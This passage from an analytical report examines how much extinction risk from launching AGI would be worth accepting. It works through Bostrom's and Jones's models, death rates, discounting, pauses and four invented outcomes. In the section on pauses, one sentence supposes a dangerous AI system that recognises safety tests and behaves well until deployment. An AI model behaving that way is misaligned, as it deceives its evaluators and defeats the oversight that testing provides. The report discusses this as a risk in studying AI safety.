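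Setting the two gains equal to the loss gives rp + m₁ = m₀(1 − p), so the right moment comes when p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). The best waiting time is then:

t* = (1/r) · ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

If the calculated wait is negative, waiting doesn't help. With Bostrom's annual death rates of 1/40 before AGI and 1/1,400 after it, and a risk of catastrophe from AGI that falls by 10% a year, the best wait is about eight months if the initial risk is 20% and nine years if it is 50% (own arithmetic).

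The best wait is longest when the risk falls at a moderate rate. For an initial risk of 50%, the best wait is zero if the risk falls by 1% a year, nine years if it falls by 10%, and four years if it falls by 50% (own arithmetic). When the risk falls slowly, waiting reduces it too little to justify the delay, and when it falls quickly, a short wait removes most of it.

An enormous benefit would not justify rushing to launch AGI despite a serious risk, because a better future increases the loss from failure as much as it increases the loss from delay. If the risk falls by 10% a year, even an infinitely good future would justify an immediate launch only if the risk were below about 19% (own arithmetic).

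### How fast people are really dying

The waits are short partly because the model assumes a death rate of 2.5% a year, about three times the real one. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 0.76% of 8.2 billion people a year (own arithmetic). The difference greatly affects the waiting time, which depends on how many people would die in the next few years, but it doesn't affect the 97%, which depends only on average lifespans.

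If the annual death rate stayed at 0.76%, the best wait for an initial risk of 20% would be 11 years instead of eight months. That correction is too large, because people now alive will die at a rising rate as they age. At a constant 0.76%, they would live another 132 years on average. A death rate that starts at 0.76% and rises by 3.7% a year fits both the present number of deaths and the average of 40 remaining years. The table compares the three assumptions, with risk falling by 10% a year (own arithmetic).

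| Risk of an immediate launch | 2.5% die each year | 0.76% die each year | 0.76%, rising with age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | No wait | No wait |
| 10% | No wait | 5 years | 3½ years |
| 20% | 8 months | 11 years | 8 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 20 years | 15 years |

At a 10% risk of extinction or similar disempowerment, replacing Bostrom's hazard with the more realistic one changes the advice from launching at once to waiting more than three years. Many experts consider that level of risk realistic, and it was the median researcher's estimate in AI Impacts' latest survey.

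The last column counts only people alive today. If people born during the wait also count once they exist, the death rate stays closer to 0.76% and the best waits are closer to those in the middle column. Critics of the paper have mostly attacked its ethics and seem to have said little about its death rate.

### Impatience and better lives

Bostrom also calculates waiting times for people who are impatient, who expect life after AGI to be better, or who value each extra year less than the one before. The table shows his results for a risk that falls by 10% a year. The first row comes from the formula above.

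| Assumptions | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk |
|---|---|---|
| No discounting, same quality of life | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 3% discounting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| 3% discounting, life twice as good | No wait | 6.7 years |
| The same, with a curvature of 0.26 | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |
| 3% discounting, life ten times as good | No wait | 4.1 years |

Greater impatience (a higher discount rate) can make the best launch date later or earlier. If AGI only lengthens life, the benefits come mostly in the distant future, so impatient people have less reason to take a risk for them now. At an initial risk of 50%, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the best wait from 10.4 years to 12.5. If AGI also makes life twice as good, impatient people want that improvement soon, and the same increase in the discount rate shortens the best wait from 7.7 years to 5.7.

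All of these waits are based on the 2.5% hazard, so they are probably too short as well. With 3% discounting and a constant death rate of 0.76%, the best wait when the risk is 20% would be 13.5 years instead of 2.6 (own arithmetic).

### How much risk wealth alone would justify

Jones finds much lower acceptable risks when AI makes people richer without lengthening their lives. In his first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of extinction, a figure he made up for illustration. Another year of AI adds 10% to consumption and puts 1% of all future life at stake, so it is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than ten years' consumption.

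A year of life is worth about six years' consumption today, and the figure rises as people get richer. How soon it reaches ten depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value:

- With γ at 1, consumption has to rise 55-fold. That takes 40 years, and the total risk of extinction is about one in three.
- With γ at 2, consumption has to rise by only 57%. That takes 4.5 years, and the total risk is 4%.
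- With γ at 3, the limit comes after 2.4 years, at a total risk of 2%.

The one-in-three result depends heavily on the assumed yearly risk. If it were 2% instead of 1%, using the AI would be worthwhile only while a year of life was worth less than five years' consumption. A year of life is already worth six, so at that risk people should not use the AI at all, even with γ at 1.

In the second model, humanity faces the whole risk at once when it adopts the AI. These are the highest risks worth accepting:

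| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With γ at 2, infinite wealth raises the value of a year of life only from 6 units to 7, which would justify a risk of one in seven if incomes otherwise did not grow. But ordinary growth of 2% a year would bring part of that gain anyway, which halves the acceptable risk to 7.1%.

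Halving the death rate raises the limit to more than a quarter because extra years don't lose value the way extra consumption does. But the model assumes that everyone faces a constant 1% chance of dying each year, which AI cuts to 0.5%, so life expectancy doubles from 100 years to 200. Real people age, so halving every death rate would add only about eight years to their lives. For someone with 40 years left, eight more would justify a risk of 17% if all years counted equally, and less with discounting (own arithmetic).

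Most of the gap between Bostrom's and Jones's headline figures therefore comes from what each expects success to bring. If AI cut the death rate in Jones's model to 1/1,400 a year, the acceptable risk at his 1% discount rate would be about 46%, before counting any gain in wealth (own arithmetic). Someone who expects abundance but doubts that AGI will stop ageing should use limits close to Jones's 2% to 5%, unless they think γ is near 1.

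In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner (2025) compare possible outcomes of advanced AI, from extinction to post-scarcity. They find that a typical person would devote substantial resources to reducing the risk of extinction, and in some cases would prefer that nobody developed such AI at all. They consider present spending on AI safety far too low. Someone with a very high break-even risk could agree, because a person who would accept a 50% risk if she had to would still pay a great deal to cut it to 5%.

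### Killing 97% of people to lengthen the other lives

In Bostrom's simplest model, a 97% chance that everyone dies has the same value as the certain death of 97% of people. Bostrom notes that p can stand for the expected share of the population that dies. If a launch killed all but 240 million of eight billion people, the survivors would live a total of 336 billion years, compared with 320 billion for everyone without the launch (own arithmetic). One critic argues that almost everybody would find this trade horrifying and should therefore reject the 97% gamble too. The gamble is even worse in one respect, because it could leave no survivors to have descendants.

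Bostrom has replied that his model shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, not when the risk would be acceptable. He adds that killing people may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to progress is not, even if the results are the same. Killing a random 97% of people would also make lives extremely unequal, which egalitarians would count against it.

The first reply is fair, but the objection still applies to his more complicated models, with lower percentages. The second is less convincing, because a company that launched a system it thought 20% likely to kill everyone would be doing more than allowing technology to progress. Jones makes the same simplification and acknowledges that many people feel extinction is worse than the same number of separate deaths. Anyone who shares that feeling should accept less risk than either formula implies.

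### People who do not exist yet

The most common complaint is that Bostrom leaves out future generations. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom finds this especially strange because Bostrom's earlier work helped make the welfare of people in the far future a central concern. Bostrom postpones the impersonal analysis to later work, but Haggstrom doesn't accept this as an excuse, since a misaligned superintelligence might arrive before that work is done.

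Bostrom has answered that he thinks the person-affecting view is at most one part of a more complicated morality, and that its implications are worth working out separately. He also points out that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live thousands of years from now. That is true, but someone can care less about future people than about present ones and still care a lot about whether any future people will exist.

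Even modest concern for later generations can considerably lower the risk worth accepting. If the initial risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year, then with Bostrom's hazard rates, people who cared only about themselves would do best to launch after nine years, when the risk is still 19%. People willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make extinction less likely would wait nearly 20 years, until the risk was 6% (own arithmetic).

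On a fully impersonal view, individual deaths while waiting to launch AGI matter much less than the chance that something else destroys humanity first. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs that background danger against the danger of launching. In the model, it could easily be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent, and selfish actors who value their own survival would accept more. If the AI risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is about 29 years with a background danger of 0.1% a year and 14 years with one of 0.5% (own arithmetic).

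Some people who care about the far future still favour speed. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* objects that Bostrom's original argument concerned threats to all intelligent life, such as an asteroid, whereas an AI that killed everyone might survive and build a civilisation. But this makes extinction less bad only if the AI's existence would be valuable, which depends on whether it would be conscious and what its life would be like, and nobody knows either of these things.

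In Jones's model, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk for infinite wealth alone from 7.1% to 3.1% when γ is 2, as one would expect. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%. Births continue at the same rate in the model, so longer lives increase the population. If the world were already full, longer lives would leave room for fewer births, and most of this effect would disappear.

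### Consent, and people who do not want 1,400 years

Haggstrom expects that the average person, asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept in order to live to 1,000, would find the question absurd and would not accept even 1%. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should give informed consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

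Bostrom notes that people's stated preferences can differ from what is good for them, because people may disagree about how risky AGI is, misunderstand their own interests or give the answer they think others expect. He thinks the effects of people's concern for their families roughly cancel out, since grandparents might want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, but younger people might want an earlier one for their parents' sake.

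These replies help explain why surveys might understate the value of a long life, but they don't address consent. People who decline an anti-ageing treatment would still face the risk of extinction. In the surveys described earlier, about a fifth to a quarter of Americans did not want to reach 120 even with guaranteed health. For them, the break-even risk depends almost entirely on how much AGI would improve an ordinary lifespan, and it could be only a few percent. A majority vote to accept the risk would still expose them to it without their consent.

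### If medicine could stop ageing without AGI

The case for accepting a high risk depends on people otherwise dying at about the ages they do now. If ordinary medicine or less advanced AI might stop ageing anyway, people would live much longer on average without AGI. With a 10% chance of a 1,400-year life without AGI, the average remaining lifespan would be 176 years, and the break-even risk would fall from 97% to 87%. The break-even risk would be 68% with a 30% chance and 49% with a 50% chance. These are our own calculations, and they ignore people who die before the treatment arrives.

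Bostrom accepts that an anti-ageing breakthrough could justify a much later launch. If people became confident that age-related decline would soon slow by 90%, waiting 50 years would carry a smaller risk of death than waiting ten years does now. He also considers a case in which the death rate falls to 1/1,400 as soon as AGI becomes available, before anyone deploys it. With 3% discounting, the best pauses become longer, but not dramatically, because impatience then matters more than mortality. With a lower discount rate, some pauses become very long.

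Critics object that Bostrom models the consequences of a longevity breakthrough without estimating how likely it is. No treatment has yet been shown to slow human ageing, so a low probability is reasonable for the next decade. It is much harder to be confident over 30 or 40 years, and those decades matter to anyone now young. Bostrom has agreed with critics that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to make a later launch more attractive.

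### A slowdown of a year or two

These models can also be used to judge a slowdown of a year or two, which some people proposed in 2026. At present death rates, about 62 million people who might otherwise have lived to benefit would die during each year of delay. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 82 million lives on average. At an initial risk of 20%, a year's delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk to about 19.5% (own arithmetic).

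If the risk fell by 10% a year, a delay of one or two years would raise average lifespan whenever the initial risk was above about 7%. With Bostrom's faster death rate, the threshold would be about 20% (own arithmetic). The median researcher reports a 10% risk, so whether a short slowdown is worthwhile depends on correcting Bostrom's death rate and on whether researchers would use the time well.

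The timing of the delay matters as well as its length. Bostrom expects safety research to be most productive just after AGI becomes available, when researchers can study the finished system and use it in their work. Progress would slow once the easiest problems were solved, so he favours moving quickly towards AGI and pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. Suppose the risk is 20% when the system is ready, halves in the first year and then falls by only 5% a year. The best pause is one year with either death rate (own arithmetic). Faster safety progress once AGI is available would make a late pause easier to defend than an early one, provided developers can study the system without losing control of it.

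A pause also gives researchers time to find out how dangerous the system is. In Bostrom's testing model, the risk could be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, all equally likely at first. The chance of failing a test equals the risk, so a system with a 20% risk fails 20% of the time. A single pass lowers the average estimate of the risk from 50% to about 20%, and a single failure raises it to about 80% (own arithmetic). The best plan is therefore to decide in advance which results would justify a launch, rather than to fix a date. The tests would be much less informative if a dangerous system could recognise them and behave well until deployment.

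Pauses can also do harm. Bostrom warns that development might move to less careful countries or secret military projects, and that computing power could accumulate during a pause and cause a sudden jump in capabilities when it ends. He prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up its own lead, because it ends when a competitor catches up. But if rivals are only a few months behind, a pause of a year or two would need an agreement between companies or governments.

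On the person-affecting view, Bostrom's most serious worry is that a temporary pause could become permanent. If a one-year pause lowered the risk from 20% to 18%, a 2% chance that nobody ever launched AGI would be enough to cancel the gain in average lifespan. If the pause halved the risk instead, it would be worthwhile unless the chance of permanent abandonment exceeded about 11% (own arithmetic). People who give future generations more weight could accept a much higher chance, because a permanent pause would deprive those now alive of their long lives but would leave humanity in existence.

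## Four outcomes scored side by side

How much risk is worth accepting depends on how good success would be, and success could take very different forms. Four invented outcomes show how much their ranking depends on the benchmark. In the baseline, people have 40 years left to live and consume 1 unit a year, which is today's American average.

- A, modest gains for all: everyone gets 60 years and three times the consumption.
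- B, long and rich lives for all: everyone gets 1,400 years and 100 times the consumption, in a society that they govern and are free to leave.
- C, long and rich lives for a few: a tenth of people get 1,400 years and 1,000 times the consumption, and the rest stay at the baseline.
- D, comfortable captivity: everyone gets the same years and goods as in B, but they have no say in how they are governed and cannot leave.

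At 2% growth, consumption would triple in about 55 years (own calculation). Jones puts the current gap between the United States and the least developed countries at about 50 to one, so a hundredfold rise would be twice that gap.

### From years and consumption to one number

If γ is 2 and a year of life is worth six years' consumption, a year at consumption c is worth 7 − 1/c. The score for A then takes three steps (own arithmetic):

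1. A year at three times today's consumption is worth 7 − 1/3 = 6.67.
2. Sixty such years are worth 400.
3. The baseline is worth 40 × 6 = 240, so A is 400/240 = 1.7 times as good.

In C, the lucky tenth get 9,799 each and everyone else gets 240. The average is 1,196, or 5.0 times the baseline.

Under the constant-hazard method described earlier, discounting at 3% reduces 40 years to 18.2, 60 years to 21.4 and 1,400 years to 32.6. Outcome A is then only 1.3 times as good as the baseline. The row that gives priority to the worse off shows the average across people of log(lifetime welfare / 240).

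| | Baseline | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years left | 40 | 60 | 1,400 | 1,400 for a tenth, 40 for the rest | 1,400 |
| Consumption | 1 | 3 | 100 | 1,000 for a tenth, 1 for the rest | 100 |
| Value of a year | 6 | 6.67 | 6.99 | 6.999 for a tenth, 6 for the rest | 6.99 |
| Average lifetime welfare | 240 | 400 | 9,786 | 1,196 | 9,786 |
| Average, relative to baseline | 1 | 1.7 | 41 | 5.0 | 41 |
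| The same, discounted at 3% | 1 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Median person, undiscounted | 1 | 1.7 | 41 | 1 | 41 |
| Average logarithm, undiscounted | 0 | 0.51 | 3.71 | 0.37 | 3.71 |
| People govern themselves and can leave | As today | As today | Yes | As today | No |
| Whole-future score, value bounded (rough judgement) | – | Below 0.5 | Up to 0.8 | Below 0.5 | 0.08 to 0.8 |
| Whole-future score, value unbounded (rough judgement) | – | Close to 0 | Close to 0 | Close to 0 | Close to 0 |

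B is at least as good as every other outcome in every row. The order of A and C depends on the benchmark, and D is far ahead of both on years and goods but behind both on freedom.

### Long lives for a few or modest gains for all

Average welfare in C is about three times that in A, but nine people in ten in C gain nothing, and the other tenth receive 82% of all the welfare. A is better for the median person and has a higher average logarithm of welfare, 0.51 compared with 0.37. By the logarithmic measure, C is only as good as a society where everyone has 1.45 times the baseline welfare (own arithmetic).

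The rules differ greatly in how many people would have to get the long lives before C beat A (own arithmetic):

- undiscounted average: 1.7% of people
- average logarithm: 14%
- average discounted at 3%: 28%
- median person: more than half

An outcome like C is easy to imagine. Bostrom notes that citizens of the country that leads AGI development might benefit more than others, and that people who take part in a successful launch might make outsized profits. He sets these questions aside, so we can't use his 1,400-year figure to judge whether to expect B or C.

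A very low discount rate is enough to put A ahead of C. The two are equal at about 0.46% a year. At 0.4%, C is slightly ahead, 1.62 to 1.56, and at 0.5%, A is slightly ahead, 1.54 to 1.51 (own arithmetic).

Expert opinion falls on both sides of that line. For *Discounting disentangled*, Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018) surveyed more than 200 academics who had published on discounting. They asked for the right rate of *pure time preference*, the rate at which a society should discount welfare simply because it comes later. The most common answer was zero, the median was 0.5% and the mean was 1.1%. The question was about public projects lasting more than a century, not one person's impatience, but the answers still suggest that 3% is high for discounting welfare.

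Impatience is therefore a weak reason to prefer A. The better reason is that A helps everyone, while C gives enormous gains to people who were no worse off than their neighbours to begin with. Someone who gives no priority to the worse off should prefer C, and can point out that it harms nobody unless the rich tenth use their wealth to control the rest.

### The same numbers with and without freedom

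B and D tie on every measure of years and goods, including QALYs and the income and health parts of the Human Development Index. They could also tie on life satisfaction. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) warns that future people could engineer their own and their children's preferences so that they were highly satisfied with mediocre circumstances. The rulers in D could engineer the preferences of the people they rule in the same way.

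B and D differ on thresholds for freedom. D fails any minimum standard that includes a say in government or the ability to leave, however long and comfortable the lives are. It also does badly on the checks for real purpose, because people's choices don't affect how their society is run and they can't refuse the arrangement as a whole. Others might still depend on them, since a man in D can have a sister who wants him to visit. B is assumed to be self-governing, so it passes that test, but an assessor would still have to find out whether anyone there needs anyone else.

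Weighting freedom in the total, instead of setting a threshold for it, would hardly affect the result. Without discounting, the lack of freedom would have to destroy 96% of each year's value before D was as bad as A, because 1,400 years can outweigh almost any loss that leaves life worth living. With 3% discounting, it would have to destroy 37% (own arithmetic).

Some people would accept that conclusion. A woman with a fatal illness might well choose D over dying next year, and it would be presumptuous to tell her she was wrong. But her choice would also bind her at age 500, when she might want to leave. A threshold is useful because it shows this loss even if an assessor decides the years are worth it.

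The tie also assumes that the rulers of D stay generous for centuries. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance each year that they permanently stop sharing the goods, and that life is then no better than not being alive. People could expect only 175 good years, and D would be worth 5.1 times the baseline instead of 41 (own arithmetic). Governments in B could turn bad too, but people there could replace them or move away. So freedom is valuable partly because it protects the years and goods, and a forecast that takes those for granted leaves this out.

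### Where they might stand as whole futures

The scores in the last two rows of the table are rough judgements, because the welfare figures can't be used to place these outcomes on a scale from extinction at 0 to the best feasible future at 1. With γ at 2, an ordinary American year already scores 6 out of a possible 7, which would make the present look nearly perfect.

On a bounded view, where value levels off early, B could score about 0.8, like Moorhouse and MacAskill's common-sense utopia. But B would also have to match their description in having no war and very little suffering among animals and digital minds. Long lives and high incomes don't guarantee either.

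A probably scores below 0.5, because nothing in it ends the moral disasters of the present, such as factory farming. Someone who cares mainly about people being free to live as they like might score it higher. C has the same flaws, plus a split between short natural lives and extraordinarily long enhanced ones, which Moorhouse and MacAskill list among the ways a future could be a moral catastrophe if inequality is bad in itself.

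D's score depends on what makes a life good. If only happiness counts, D could match B at 0.8. If the value of a future is the product of several factors, and D equals B on all of them except freedom, where it scores a tenth as much, D gets 0.08 (this report's arithmetic). Moorhouse and MacAskill similarly argue that a future full of happy engineered drones could fall far short of ideal, no matter how varied the drones were.

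On an unbounded view, where value keeps growing with resources, all four outcomes score close to 0 unless something much larger follows. Even a common-sense utopia scores only 0.0001 in Moorhouse and MacAskill's example. A 1% chance of later reaching the best feasible future would be worth a hundred times as much (own arithmetic), so what later generations can still do matters most on this view. A might beat B if it left more options open, and D would probably come last because nobody outside the government could correct its mistakes.

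The people in B would have wonderful lives even if their future scored 0.0001. A score near 0 means that a future is only a tiny fraction as good as the best feasible one, and a contributor to the *better futures discussion thread with fin moorhouse* warns against reading such a fraction as "barren" or neutral.

### Common errors and how to spot them

Comparing an AGI outcome with life today can overstate the gain, because life may also improve without AGI. Suppose that without AGI people would come to have 50 years left and twice today's consumption. The correct baseline is then 325, not 240, and A is only 1.2 times as good as that baseline. Comparing with today can also hide losses. If nine-tenths of people in C stay where they are today, they end up 26% worse off than they would have been without AGI (own arithmetic). A baseline made up of present-day figures, with no growth or medical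 progress, is a sign of this error.

Readers can mistake an average for the typical result. In outcome C, the average is 5.0 times the baseline, but nine people in ten get 1 times the baseline and the tenth gets 41 times. The warning sign is an average that is far above the median or reported without one. Readers can then ask what share of people would notice any change.

The rich in C consume ten times as much as people in B, but their lifetime welfare is only 0.1% higher. Extra wealth may really be useless to them, or welfare in B may already be so close to the formula's upper limit that the formula can't reflect any further benefit. *The Economics of p(doom)* notes that this limit is an assumption that comes with choosing a γ above 1, and nobody has measured how good life can get.

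The sign of a ceiling in the formula is a result that barely changes when an input rises tenfold. One remedy is to repeat the calculation with a formula that has no ceiling. With γ at 1, the rich in C are 22% better off than people in B, and C's average rises from 5.0 to 8.4. A still beats C with 3% discounting, for the median person and on the average logarithm (own arithmetic), so the ceiling doesn't explain why the ranking of A and C changes.

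If a life of 1,400 years is scored as only about twice as good as one of 40, with no explanation, that is a sign of a hidden discount rate. Discount rates have decided large public arguments before. Drupp and colleagues report that the economists Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus reached radically different conclusions about climate policy, with central rates of 1.4% and 4.5%. A benefit a century away counts about 20 times as much at Stern's rate as at Nordhaus's (own arithmetic).

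An estimate needs to state what its discount rate covers, because a single figure can combine several reasons for discounting. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* sets a rate of 3.5% for short-term public projects in Britain. *Findings and Recommendations Green Book Discount Rate Review* divides this into 0.5% for pure time preference, 2% for people becoming richer and 1% for the risk of catastrophe. Applying the full 3.5% to the welfare figures above would count the effect of wealth twice, since the formula already gives less value to extra consumption when people are rich. The 1% should be included only if the mortality hazard leaves out catastrophes.

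For very long projects, the Treasury's method tests a pure time preference of zero as well as 0.5%. Doing the same here would show that A wins narrowly at 0.5% and C wins easily at zero.
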